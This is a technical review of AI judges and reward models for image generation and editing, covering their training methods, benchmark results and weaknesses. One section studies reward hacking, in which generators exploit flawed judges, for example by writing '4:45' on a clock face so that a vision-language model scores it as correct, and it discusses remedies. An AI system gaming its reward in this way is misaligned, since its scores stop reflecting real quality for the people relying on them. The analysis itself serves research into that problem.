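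The teacher then rereads each of its explanations without the human choice and identifies which image the explanation favours. If that image differs from the one people chose, the trainers drop the explanation. About 72% pass, leaving roughly 57,600 pairs. Rejected explanations typically praise both images vaguely or favour the wrong one, even though the teacher saw the human choice when it wrote them.

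The student, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL-8B, then learns to write the surviving explanations from the prompt and images alone. Because the student must also score single images, the teacher assesses each image separately. The teacher gets the pairwise explanation as a hint but must not mention it. The student learns to reproduce these assessments too.

Wang and colleagues present the filter as a way to reject hallucinations, but the instruction they print for it contains only the user's prompt and the explanation, with no images. The filter can therefore catch a false claim only when the claim leads to the wrong choice. Suppose people preferred the image with three apples, and the teacher wrongly writes that the table in the other image is warped. The explanation still favours the preferred image, so it passes.

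### Reasons as hidden variables

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical justification for the three steps. Call the prompt and the two images x, the human choice y, and the reasons z. Nobody recorded z, so they treat it as a hidden variable. A student that writes reasons and then chooses should make the human choices probable, averaged over all the reasons it might write:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z), summed over every possible z

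Nobody can sum over every possible text. The standard way around this is to bring in a second distribution, q(z | x, y), which here is the teacher's reasons when it knows the choice. That gives a lower bound:

log P(y | x) ≥ average of log P(y | x, z) over the teacher's reasons − KL( q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x) )

The first term is high when the teacher's reasons lead to the choice people made, and the filter selects for such reasons. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the teacher's reasons are from those the student would write without knowing the choice. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's reasons reduces this divergence.

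Suppose there are only two reasons for the apples, "A has the right number" and "B has better light". The student writes each of them half the time. It picks A 90% of the time after the first and 30% of the time after the second, so it picks A with probability 0.60, and ln 0.60 = −0.51. If people chose A and the teacher always writes the first reason, the log-probability term is ln 0.9 = −0.11 and the divergence is ln(1/0.5) = 0.69, so the bound is −0.80. Once the student also learns to write the first reason every time, the divergence is zero, and the bound and the log-probability of A both equal −0.11.

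The derivation covers only pairs of images, so the single-image assessments go beyond it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. These assessments rely on the assumption that the principles people use to compare two images also apply to a single image.

### Are these the reasons people had?

The formula doesn't measure whether an explanation gives the person's actual reason, because it counts any text that predicts the choice as a good reason, which is how Wang and colleagues define "explanatory". Suppose a person picked the image with four apples because they liked the light. The teacher, knowing that choice, might write that the other image has implausible shadows. That explanation predicts the choice perfectly, but it isn't the reason the person made it. The teacher's form makes this more likely because it has no heading for taste, although composition counts towards visual quality.

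The teacher will often have to justify a choice it would not have made, as GPT-4o did when it wrote reasons for LLaVA-Critic's pairs. Without a hint, Qwen3-VL-32B agrees with people on 64% to 67% of pairs of generated images, depending on the benchmark. If the training pairs are similar, the hint contradicts the teacher's own choice about a third of the time. In some of those cases the hint will lead the teacher to a real fault it had missed, which is the main attraction of the method, but in others the teacher will make up a fault. Wang and colleagues could have estimated how often this happens by giving the teacher the wrong choice and counting how many explanations still passed the filter, but they do not report such a test.

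In *RubricRM* (August 2026), Kan, Wang and colleagues also showed their teacher model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the human choice. They had it write weighted criteria for each prompt and score both images on them, then dropped any example in which the weighted total favoured the rejected image. They warn that the criteria are not "guaranteed causal explanations of a decision". The same caution applies to RationalRewards, whose critiques may point to real faults but are poor evidence of what people care about.

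### Agreement with people

Wang and colleagues tested the student on Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), GenAI-Bench and EditReward-Bench. MMRB2 is a set of expert preferences, while EditReward-Bench covers only edits and has just 133 pairs. The table gives preference accuracy in percent.

| Judge | MMRB2, images | GenAI-Bench, images | MMRB2, edits | GenAI-Bench, edits | EditReward-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
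| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 59.4 | 55.1 | 61.7 | 50.1 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, the teacher | 64.1 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 76.3 | 64.2 |
| Student trained without the known preferences | 57.4 | 59.3 | 65.6 | 62.8 | 56.8 |
| RationalRewards | 64.2 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 80.1 | 66.2 |
| EditReward, a scalar scorer for edits | – | – | 67.2 | 65.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 60.5 | 68.2 | 69.3 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 66.2 | 71.3 | 78.9 | 71.3 |
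| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 73.1 | 74.9 | 80.5 | 72.2 |

The student matches or beats a teacher four times its size on every test. It also beats EditReward on edits, by 14 points on GenAI-Bench.

For generated images, the comparison with scalar scorers is much closer. Wang and colleagues write that RationalRewards beats all open scalar models by a substantial margin. Among the models they count as scalar, their table gives generated-image results only for UnifiedReward, which gives its verdicts as text and scored 59.8% on MMRB2 and 67.9% on GenAI-Bench. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2, in its comparison. HPSv3 scored 60.2% on MMRB2, four points below RationalRewards, but 70.8% on GenAI-Bench, one point above. Even PickScore, from 2023, scored 70.0% on GenAI-Bench when Kan and colleagues tested it.

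RationalRewards beat GPT-4.1 on four of the five tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro on both halves of GenAI-Bench, but it trailed Gemini 3 Pro on every test. Other open judges have since overtaken it on images. The 9-billion-parameter RubricRM, for example, reached 72.0% on MMRB2 and 74.1% on GenAI-Bench.

For the control in the third row, Wang and colleagues trained the same small model on the same amount of data, but the teacher wrote its judgments without knowing which image people had preferred. This student scored 6.8 points lower than RationalRewards on MMRB2's images and 17.3 points lower on GenAI-Bench's edits. On MMRB2's images it even scored slightly lower than the untrained model. So copying a stronger model is not enough, which agrees with the poor results of pure imitation in LLaVA-Critic-R1 and UnifiedReward-Think.

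Wang and colleagues conclude that the structured explanations caused the gain. However, RationalRewards also learned from 80,000 human choices that the control never saw, and those choices alone might explain much of the gain. A fairer control would train the same model on the same choices with verdicts but no explanations. They also did not test the finished judge without its reasoning, a change that made little difference for UnifiedReward-Think.

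The claim that RationalRewards needs 10 to 20 times less data than comparable scorers is also doubtful. EditReward used 200,000 pairs. That is 2.5 times the 80,000 that RationalRewards used, or nearly seven times its editing pairs alone. Wang and colleagues put UnifiedReward's data at more than a million pairs, but its developers list about 236,000 samples.

### Training generators with the scores

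Wang and colleagues trained image generators with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images, and RationalRewards scores each one. Training then moves the generator towards the images that scored above the group's average and away from the others.

The trainers do not use the critique text directly. For each image, they average the scores for the aspects that apply, with equal weights. Suppose the image with three apples gets 4.0 for following the prompt and 2.8 for visual quality, an average of 3.4. The one with four apples gets 3.0 and 3.9, an average of 3.45, and wins. Even if the critique clearly describes the miscount, the generator never receives it.

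The next table compares rewards, where the scalar reward is MultiReward for generated images and EditReward for edits. The first three columns show scores on UniGenBench++, which tests how well images follow prompts, and the last two show scores on ImgEdit-Bench, which tests editing.

| Reward used in training | FLUX.1-dev | SD-3.5-Medium | Qwen-Image | FLUX.1 Kontext | Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
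| No training | 61.0 | 60.7 | 78.4 | 3.52 | 4.27 |
| Scalar reward | 60.1 | 62.6 | 75.6 | 3.66 | 4.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B as judge | 66.5 | 66.7 | 80.2 | 3.67 | 4.25 |
| RationalRewards | 70.3 | 70.6 | 82.6 | 3.84 | 4.38 |

RationalRewards gave the best result with all five generators. It also beat its teacher, although the two have similar accuracy on some of the preference tests. Wang and colleagues attribute this to more stable scoring, since an untrained judge may give clearly different scores to two images of similar quality, which adds noise to training.

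SD-3.5-Medium improved by nearly ten points overall, but its text-rendering score fell from 15.2 to 10.1, while MultiReward raised it to 21.8. A fine-tuned Qwen model scores UniGenBench++, and RationalRewards is also a Qwen model, so the two may share some preferences. Wang and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained generators.

Selecting among more images can produce a similar gain without training. In *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps* (2025), Sabour, Albergo and colleagues had FLUX.1-dev generate 16 times as many images per prompt and kept those that a different judge scored highest. This raised the model's UniGenBench++ score from 61.8 to 70.9. Training is still useful because selection requires extra computation for every prompt.

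A reward also has to keep distinguishing between images as the generator improves. Bai and colleagues measured this with two judges that write before scoring. After 300 training steps, the spread of scores within a group had fallen by 15% with their own 9-billion-parameter judge and by 51% with EditScore, a 72-billion-parameter judge. The two trained editors ended up about equally good, so the wider spread had not yet produced better images, though it might help in longer training.

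Scores can also become too extreme. Bai and colleagues first trained their judge with a reward based on the Bradley-Terry formula. This reward keeps growing as the gap between two images' scores widens, even after the judge has ranked them correctly, so the scores drifted towards the two ends of the scale. The team then replaced it with a reward that stops growing once an image's score is far enough from the other image's average score.

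### Rewriting the prompt instead

The text of the critique becomes useful when RationalRewards improves the request without changing the generator. The generator makes an image, and RationalRewards scores it, explains the scores and writes a more specific version of the request. If any aspect scores below 3.0, the generator makes a second image from the new version. Wang and colleagues allow only one rewrite, so each request produces at most two images. They describe no comparison between the two, so a bad rewrite could replace a decent image.

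Their tables report the loop only for editing. PICA-Bench, in the last column, tests whether edits respect physics, for example whether reflections are right.

| Editor | ImgEdit-Bench | GEdit-Bench | PICA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 3.52 | 6.51 | 41.1 |
| trained with RationalRewards | 3.84 | 7.37 | 44.3 |
| with the rewriting loop | 4.01 | 7.23 | 48.1 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 4.27 | 7.56 | 49.7 |
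| trained with RationalRewards | 4.38 | 8.29 | 54.1 |
| with the rewriting loop | 4.43 | 8.33 | 55.7 |

The loop did better than training in five of the six comparisons. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that generators can already make good images but often receive inadequate prompts. They acknowledge that extra detail in a prompt might help any generator.

It isn't clear which generator the loop started from. The abstract presents the loop as an alternative to training, but in the discussion of the results, it raises the already trained FLUX editor's ImgEdit-Bench score from 3.84 to 4.01. If so, training added 0.32 and the loop added another 0.17, so the table wouldn't show that rewriting beats training.

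The clearest evidence that looking at the first image helps comes from PICA-Bench, where Wang and colleagues also tried PromptEnhance, which expands the request before the generator makes an image. PromptEnhance raised FLUX.1 Kontext to 45.3 and Qwen-Image-Edit to 51.0, and the loop scored 2.8 and 4.7 points higher. If the loop started from the trained editors, though, some of that difference came from the training.

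The loop takes little compute per image, but it has to run for every image. The critique and rewrite take about 0.4 seconds, and generating the second image takes additional time. Wang and colleagues report that training takes about 384 GPU-hours per generator in one place and about 16 in another. If the critique occupies one GPU, 0.4 seconds per image adds up to 16 GPU-hours after 144,000 images and 384 after about 3.5 million. Rewriting therefore suits someone making a few thousand images, while a large service might prefer to train the generator.

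### What a generator can do to a flawed judge

Reward hacking means getting a high score from an imperfect reward while doing worse at what the reward was meant to measure. Training makes this likely because it optimizes for high scores, including those the judge gives by mistake.

A judge with good preference accuracy can still provide a bad training signal. Suppose 2% of a generator's images contain a flaw that the judge wrongly rewards. In a test on randomly chosen images, the flaw would affect few verdicts. But if training uses 16 images per prompt, about 28% of these groups contain at least one image with the flaw (1 − 0.98^16). If the judge scores that image above its group's average, training makes the flaw more common in the next round.

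In 2025, Sabour and colleagues tried to generate an image of an analog clock showing exactly 4:45, which image generators often get wrong. During generation, their method predicted the finished image, had a vision-language model score the prediction, and adjusted the image in the direction that raised the score, all without training the generator. The vision-language model answered "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?", and the score was based on how much more probable "yes" was than "no".

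The search found an image with "4:45" written on the clock's face. The hands did not show that time, but the judge gave the image a high score.

Sabour and colleagues first tried longer questions that ruled out such tricks. This worked when there were only a few to rule out, but the search tended to get stuck with four or more conditions. Adding up the scores for several simple questions was more reliable. For the clock, they asked whether the hour hand was between 4 and 5, whether the minute hand was at 9, and whether the second hand was at 12. Writing "4:45" on the face doesn't raise the score on any of these questions.

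In training, a reward's flaws can spread to everything a generator makes. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a small image generator, Janus-Pro, with different rewards. HPSv2 led to unrealistic, oversaturated colours, and the other quality measures began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Using an object detector or a model that checks images against their prompts led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Each reward improved the measures most like itself, while others got worse. Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave steadier gains, but some of the colour problem remained.

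Distorted objects appeared under every reward, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues tested whether reward models notice such faults, using 202 pairs of images in which one was clean and the other visibly distorted. Models earned one point for preferring the clean image and half a point for a tie. HPSv2 scored 53%, barely better than guessing, and ImageReward scored 68%. UnifiedReward scored 65%, mostly because ties on 92 pairs lowered its score. It chose correctly in 78% of the remaining pairs.

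Their remedy, ArtifactReward, asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic faults, using a question refined automatically on about 200 labelled images. It preferred the clean image in 80% of the 202 pairs and the distorted one in 39. When Hong and colleagues added it to HPSv2 in training, the generator's realism score on WISE, a benchmark that GPT-4o marks, rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while its aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. The gain in realism seems worth the aesthetic loss, but a generator could learn to exploit ArtifactReward's mistakes too.

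Reward hacking can have causes besides the judge. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes CPS, a method whose developers traced some reward hacking to the way the generator samples images. Too much randomness in sampling leaves noise in the image, which a reward model may mistake for fine texture.

Wang and colleagues argue that RationalRewards resists reward hacking because it has to write a justification before giving each score. In their example, training Qwen-Image with MultiReward raised the reward while the images became visibly worse. With RationalRewards, the reward and the benchmark scores rose together. This is encouraging, but the two rewards differ in much more than whether they write justifications, so the comparison doesn't show that the justifications caused the better result.

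A written justification can also repeat the judge's mistake. A judge could write that the altered clock shows 4:45 as requested, then give it full marks. The questions about the hands worked because they made the judge check the details that determine the time. RationalRewards scores the same broad aspects for every prompt, and its instructions don't tell it to check the hands.

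## ReasonEdit and ImageDoctor: training the critique as well as the verdict

A judge rewarded only for the right choice can still write a false critique, and RationalRewards' filter doesn't prevent this. Experiments with text judges suggest that the problem is common. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), language models often picked the better of two answers but wrote a flawed critique, whereas they almost never solved a mathematics problem through invalid reasoning. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), training on choices alone made a judge's reasons agree less with the reasons people had given. Adding a reward for the reasons reversed the decline, and agreement rose from 25% to 37%.

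ReasonEdit and ImageDoctor, two visual judges from 2026, are trained on more than verdicts. ReasonEdit, from May, also learns from people's ratings of critiques, and ImageDoctor learns from marks people made on the faulty parts of images. By comparison, an image-editing judge from April was trained with reinforcement learning on verdicts alone.

### ReasonEdit: people rate the critiques

ReasonEdit takes a source image, an edited image and the editing instruction, then scores visual quality, how well the edit follows the instruction, and how well it preserves everything else. It also writes a critique. For the instruction "Add a bird under the plane", it wrote that no bird is visible and that the editor seems to have redrawn the whole scene with a different plane.

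Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonEdit*, had nine smaller models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, write critiques of about 12,700 edits. Five annotators then rated each of the 113,898 critiques from 1 to 5 on three qualities:

- **Logicality:** whether the conclusions follow from the critique's own observations.
- **Accuracy:** whether its claims match the images and the instruction.
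- **Usefulness:** whether it helps someone diagnose what went wrong.

The researchers dropped one annotator who gave high marks to almost everything, which left about 1.37 million ratings. Annotators use the scale differently, so the researchers converted each rating to a percentile among that annotator's own ratings. If an annotator gives half of all critiques a 3 or less and another 30% a 4, a 4 counts as the 65th percentile, the middle of that band. They averaged the percentiles and mapped the average onto a normal curve, where a middling critique gets 0.

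A second model, RE-Reward, learned to predict these ratings. It has 4 billion parameters, takes in the images, the instruction and a critique, and outputs three scalar scores without writing any text. On critiques of images it had not trained on, its SRCC with the human ratings was 0.896 for logicality, 0.932 for accuracy and 0.943 for usefulness. Gemini 3 Flash, without special training, reached 0.844, 0.859 and 0.868.

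### How the ratings enter training

ReasonEdit starts from the vision-language model Qwen3.5-9B. The first training stage was supervised fine-tuning on about 12,000 human-reviewed critiques. Some were the best-rated critiques from the nine models, and larger models such as GPT-5.4 wrote the rest. During this stage, a regression head also learned to predict the average human scores for each edit.

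GRPO came next. ReasonEdit writes four critiques of the same edit, and RE-Reward's three grades for each one give its reward:

reward = 0.3 × logicality + 0.4 × accuracy + 0.3 × usefulness

Accuracy has the largest weight because Chen and colleagues consider it a prerequisite for the other two, but the formula does not enforce that. A critique graded 0.0 for accuracy and 1.0 and 0.9 for the other two scores 0.57, while one graded 0.7 for accuracy and 0.4 for each of the others scores 0.52. Such cases may be rare, since a rater is unlikely to call a false critique useful, but a minimum grade for accuracy would have ruled them out.

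The critique has no effect on ReasonEdit's scores, because the regression head computes them from the network's state after it processes the input and before it writes the critique. A score-only mode therefore performs exactly as well and takes 1 second instead of 20. When the researchers computed the scores after the critique, the SRCC was 0.907 or 0.915, depending on the position, compared with 0.932 for scoring first. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with text judges. However, scoring first means that ReasonEdit's score may not reflect the faults its critique lists.

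### What the critique reward added

ReasonEdit's human scores came from EBench-18K, a collection of edits. On held-out edits from that collection, ReasonEdit's SRCC was 0.927 for visual quality, 0.921 for following the instruction and 0.947 for preservation. The best earlier model, LMM4Edit, reached 0.914, 0.883 and 0.905. ReasonEdit also did well on tests from other groups. It picked the preferred edit in 83.9% of GenAI-Bench's editing pairs, compared with 65.7% for the scalar scorer EditReward and the 80.1% reported in the RationalRewards paper.

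The ablation shows what each training stage contributed. ROUGE measures how many words a critique shares with a reference critique.

| Version, all from Qwen3.5-9B | SRCC with human scores | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.496 | 0.171 |
| GRPO only | 0.844 | 0.094 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.903 | 0.470 |
| Both (ReasonEdit) | 0.932 | 0.547 |

Without the critique reward, the SRCC drops from 0.932 to 0.903. Versions built on two other base models lost 0.020 and 0.025. Training for better critiques may therefore improve the scores too, but the researchers also continued to train the regression head on human scores during GRPO to keep it from drifting. This score training probably explains why GRPO alone raised the SRCC from 0.496 to 0.844, since the critique reward does not depend on the score. They did not report a version with the extra score training and no critique reward,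 so the critique reward's share of the gain is unknown.

The evidence on critique quality is also indirect. After GRPO, ReasonEdit's critiques were closer to the references on all four text-similarity measures, which at least suggests that the model had not started writing strange critiques to raise its RE-Reward score. But a critique can resemble its reference and still be wrong, since "the hat is still blue" and "the hat is now red" share most of their words. ReasonEdit acknowledges that the finished judge is sometimes too harsh on good edits. The judge also struggles with small text and subtle changes to a person's identity, partly because it was trained on images of at most 512 × 512 pixels.

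### Who checks the grader?

RE-Reward's grades limit how truthful ReasonEdit's critiques can become, and those grades rest on ratings by four people, who spent about 900 hours on them. That is about 7 seconds per critique rating if 900 hours is their combined time, or about 28 seconds if each person spent 900 hours. Either is short for reading a critique, checking it against two images and choosing three marks. Agreement between the annotators was moderate to good.

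RE-Reward's high correlations may also overstate how well it judges critiques. Chen and colleagues used different source images for training and testing, but the same nine models wrote the critiques for both. RE-Reward could therefore do well partly by recognising the style of a weak model. Its task during GRPO is harder, because it must rank four critiques by one model that was not among the nine, and the researchers give no correlation for critiques by a single model. The most convincing check would be to have the annotators rate a few hundred of ReasonEdit's critiques from before and after GRPO.

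*EnGRICH* (2026), which concerns text judges, ties the grading of critiques more closely to what people wrote. GPT-5.5 turns a person's written feedback into a checklist of three to seven points, then matches the claims in a critique to those points one to one. The grade is

F1 = 2M / (a + h)

where M is the total strength of the matches, a is the number of claims in the critique and h is the number of points on the checklist. A critique with eight claims, four of which fully match a five-point checklist, gets 8/13 = 0.62. Four more unmatched claims would lower that to 8/17 = 0.47, so padding doesn't pay. Anyone can compare the checklist with the original feedback, although GPT-5.5 still does the matching, and a real fault that the person didn't mention counts against the critique.

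### An editing judge trained on wins and losses

*Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge called Edit-RRM without grading its critiques during reinforcement learning. For each edit, another model, Seed-1.5-VL, first writes about ten yes-or-no questions on whether the edit follows the instruction, preserves the rest of the image and looks good. Edit-RRM answers them in writing, then scores the edit from 0 to 10.

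The supervised stage did check the content of the reasoning. Several models wrote reasoning for each edit, Seed-1.5-VL decided the correct answer to each question, and the trainers kept the reasoning with the most correct answers.

The second stage, Group Contrastive Preference Optimization (GCPO), uses about 10,000 pairs of edits with human preferences. People compared two edits, but Edit-RRM scores one at a time, so GCPO has it evaluate each edit in a pair several times. Each evaluation's reward is the share of the other edit's scores that are lower than its own if it scored the preferred edit, or higher if it scored the rejected one.

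Suppose the preferred edit gets scores of 8, 7, 6 and 4, and the rejected edit gets 7, 5, 5 and 3. The rewards for the preferred edit's evaluations are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. GCPO subtracts their mean, 0.69, so the evaluation that gave an 8 has an advantage of +0.31, the middle two have +0.06 and the one that gave a 4 has −0.44. For the rejected edit, the evaluation that gave a 3 has +0.31 and the one that gave a 7 has −0.44. Training then makes high scores for the preferred edit and low scores for the rejected one more probable, whether or not the reasons given for them are true.

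Once every score for the preferred edit is higher than every score for the rejected one, all the advantages are zero. This avoids the drift towards extreme scores that Bai and colleagues saw with their Bradley-Terry reward.

GCPO raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 75.4% to 82.2% on Guo and colleagues' own test and from 73.3% to 78.2% on a public benchmark from the EditScore team. A 3-billion-parameter version gained only 2.7 points on Guo and colleagues' test. The first stage used no human preferences, so the gain may come as much from the 10,000 human labels as from GCPO. Guo and colleagues did not compare GCPO with a simpler method trained on the same pairs.

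ReasonEdit has a newer and larger base model than Edit-RRM but scored only 0.3 points higher, at 78.5%, on what appears to be the same public benchmark. This comparison gives little evidence that rewarding the critique makes the verdict more accurate.

The final score can also follow the checks only loosely, as one published evaluation shows. The task was to turn a modern garage into a Chinese-style one with two sports cars inside. Edit-RRM answered yes to eight of the ten questions and faulted the edit only for changing details of the cars. It then considered whether those details mattered, since the instruction was about style, and gave a score of 7.

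Training the editor FLUX.1 Kontext with Edit-RRM as the reward raised its overall score on GEdit-Bench from 5.77 to 6.24. Training with the version without GCPO reached 6.20, so the more accurate judge barely improved the editor further. GCPO made more difference with the smaller judge, raising the editor's score from 5.63 to 6.10. When people compared the trained editor with the original, the share of comparisons in which they preferred the trained editor was 23.2 percentage points higher than the share in which they preferred the original.

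### ImageDoctor: where the faults are

*ImageDoctor* (Yuxiang Guo, Liu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) judges generated images and marks where their faults are. It first lists the coordinates of boxes around suspicious regions, then writes an assessment, and finally scores plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. A small decoder also draws two heatmaps, one for unrealistic parts and one for parts that don't match the prompt.

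One prompt was for a red-haired recruiter "drinking lemonade and making a lot of phone calls". ImageDoctor listed four boxes and wrote that the person was doing neither, that the hands holding the phone and the glass were distorted, and that the liquid looked unnatural. It scored the image 0.58 for matching the prompt and 0.42 for plausibility.

The training data, RichHF-18K, includes 16,000 images for which people gave the four scores and marked the faults. The base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, first learned to predict the scores alone. The researchers then drew boxes around the marked faults, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the boxed images, and had it write assessments to fit the human scores. RationalRewards also had its teacher model explain a judgment it was given, but without faults marked by people.

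The last stage was GRPO with three rewards, for scores close to the human ones, accurate heatmaps and well-placed boxes. The box reward is higher when the boxes cover all the marked faults, include little else and don't overlap. If people marked no faults, the judge gets the full box reward for drawing no boxes and nothing for drawing any. None of the rewards measures the quality of the assessment's sentences.

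This table gives the average Pearson correlation with the four human scores and the correlation between predicted and human heatmaps.

| Version | Human scores | Unrealistic parts | Mismatched parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes or assessment | 0.655 | 0.532 | 0.165 |
| Boxes only | 0.708 | 0.542 | 0.190 |
| Assessment only | 0.714 | 0.534 | 0.160 |
| Boxes and assessment | 0.720 | 0.558 | 0.224 |
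| After GRPO without the box reward | 0.734 | 0.566 | 0.225 |
| After GRPO (finished ImageDoctor) | 0.741 | 0.571 | 0.225 |
| Finished ImageDoctor, told to skip the text | 0.729 | 0.569 | 0.219 |

Pointing to faults raised the correlation with human judgments by 0.053 and writing an assessment raised it by 0.059, though some of both gains may come from the additional training. Doing both was hardly better than doing either. Adding boxes to the assessment raised the correlation by only 0.006, and the box reward added 0.007. With 955 test images, a correlation near 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.016. Comparing two versions on the same images is more precise, but differences this small could still be due to chance.

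Skipping the text cost 0.012, so ImageDoctor, like UnifiedReward-Think, keeps most of what it learned from written reasoning when it answers directly.

The heatmaps are much better at locating unrealistic parts of an image than parts that don't match the prompt. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to disagreement among the annotators about which regions to mark. Some mismatches also have no obvious location, such as when the prompt asks for a dog and the image has none.

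Knowing where an image's flaws are can help train a generator, even if it barely improves the scores. In DenseFlow-GRPO, the researchers' method for training generators, each pixel's reward is the image's score multiplied by one minus the heatmap's value there. In an image with a score of 0.8, a clean pixel gets 0.8 and a pixel with a heatmap value of 0.5 gets 0.4. When the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way, its ImageReward score rose from 0.818 to 1.100, compared with 1.029 when they used only ImageDoctor's overall scores. Two other automatic scorers gave the same ranking, but there were no human ratings.

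*SpatialFlow-GRPO* (2026) takes a similar approach to image editing. Its reward model, trained on 14,276 edits with annotated regions, scores each edited region and the background separately. An editing model that changes a shirt correctly but recolours the wall behind it can get a high reward for the shirt and a low one for the wall.

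## Multimodal RewardBench 2: agreement with expert preferences, with and without a critique

ReasonEdit, ImageDoctor and the other judges so far were mostly evaluated on tests their own developers chose, and many of those tests use images from old generators. Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), which researchers at Meta released in December 2025, uses newer generators and harder prompts. The researchers were also not promoting a judge of their own.

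### How the benchmark works

Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, collected 1,000 pairs of outputs with expert preferences for each of four tasks:

- **Text-to-image:** two images made from one prompt.
- **Image editing:** two edits that follow the same instruction, with one to three source images.
- **Interleaved generation:** two sequences that mix text and pictures, such as an illustrated guide.
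- **Multimodal reasoning:** two worked answers to a question about images. Some include sketches that the model made along the way.

The outputs came from 23 models and agents (systems in which a model calls other tools).

For the first three tasks, Hu and colleagues removed easy pairs before human annotation. Nine judges, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5, compared each pair twice, once in each order. The researchers removed a pair if at least 90% of these 18 verdicts (17 or 18) agreed.

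This filter lowers every judge's accuracy, probably most for the nine judges on the panel used for filtering. Suppose two judges are each right on 80 of 100 pairs, and the filter removes 40 pairs that the first judge and the rest of the panel got right. The first judge is then right on 40 of the remaining 60, or 67%. If the second judge was not on the panel and got two of the removed pairs wrong, it is right on 42 of the 60, or 70%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were on the panel, while Gemini 3 Pro and the Qwen3-VL models were not. Hu and colleagues argue that the threshold is high enough to remove only near-trivial pairs.

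Three professional annotators, paid $85 an hour, then compared each remaining pair without knowing which models had made the outputs. Hu and colleagues dropped pairs on which the ratings differed widely, averaged close to the middle or produced a tie. About half of the 5,900 pairs remained, and on those the annotators agreed 95.6% of the time. Agreement was this high partly because the filtering removed pairs on which people disagreed. ImageReward's annotators agreed far less often on ordinary pairs. The filtering also makes it hard to attribute a judge's mistakes on MMRB2 to differences in taste.

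The reasoning pairs differ because their questions have correct answers. The preferred response has the right answer, and none of three annotators found a major error in its reasoning. The rejected response either has the wrong answer or reaches the right one through reasoning that all three found seriously flawed.

Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and both verdicts count. A judge that always picks the first output therefore scores exactly 50%.

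### The best judges

The table gives accuracy in percent as of January 2026.

| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4 | 57.1 | 48.4 | 47.5 |

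Gemini 3 Pro still gets about a quarter of the image pairs wrong. GPT-4o, which generated the training text for LLaVA-Critic and for the first stage of UnifiedReward-Think, performs close to chance on reasoning.

In the text-to-image task, judges did worst on prompts from WISE, which require world knowledge to work out what the picture should show. Gemini 3 Pro scored 71.2% on them, GPT-5 66.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61.7% and GPT-4o 52.3%. There are only 111 WISE pairs, so each figure could easily be off by several points, but nearly all the strong judges scored lower on them than on other prompts. In the editing task, instructions that combine several source images were hard to judge. Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.5% on these, compared with 84.6% on edits that involve a lot of text.

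Judges were also more accurate when comparing outputs from different models than outputs from the same one. On images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.7% on pairs from different generators and 70.4% on pairs from the same generator. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%. The same-generator figures matter more for training, because the outputs compared there all come from the generator being trained.

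On the reasoning task, judges strongly favoured answers with images. GPT-5 agreed with annotators 88.2% of the time when they preferred an answer with images over a text-only one, but only 38.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing, when they preferred the text-only answer. Gemini 3 Pro had the same bias, with a smaller gap of 17.9 points.

Asking a judge several times barely helps. Hu and colleagues took the majority of nine verdicts from each judge, and the largest improvement was from 71.3% to 72.5%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Qwen3-VL models did not improve. If each verdict had an independent 71.3% chance of being right on every pair, a majority of nine would be right about 92% of the time. The judges must therefore make mostly the same mistakes every time, which more sampling doesn't fix.

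Accuracy on MMRB2 seems to predict how useful a judge is. Hu and colleagues had seven judges each pick the best of eight outputs in a knockout, then scored the winners on separate benchmarks. A judge's MMRB2 accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the resulting scores on every task. For example, when GPT-5 chose among outputs from the image generator FLUX, FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench rose from 73% to 79%.

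### Where scalar scorers and trained judges stand

Several of the reward models that Hu and colleagues tested share a base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which makes them easier to compare.

| Model | How it reaches a verdict | Text-to-image accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | scalar scorer, older base | 54.0 |
| HPSv2 | scalar scorer, older base | 54.7 |
| PickScore | scalar scorer, older base | 58.6 |
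| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | compares the two images, no preference training | 50.4 |
| VQAScore | Qwen2.5-VL-7B's probability of "yes", no preference training | 58.3 |
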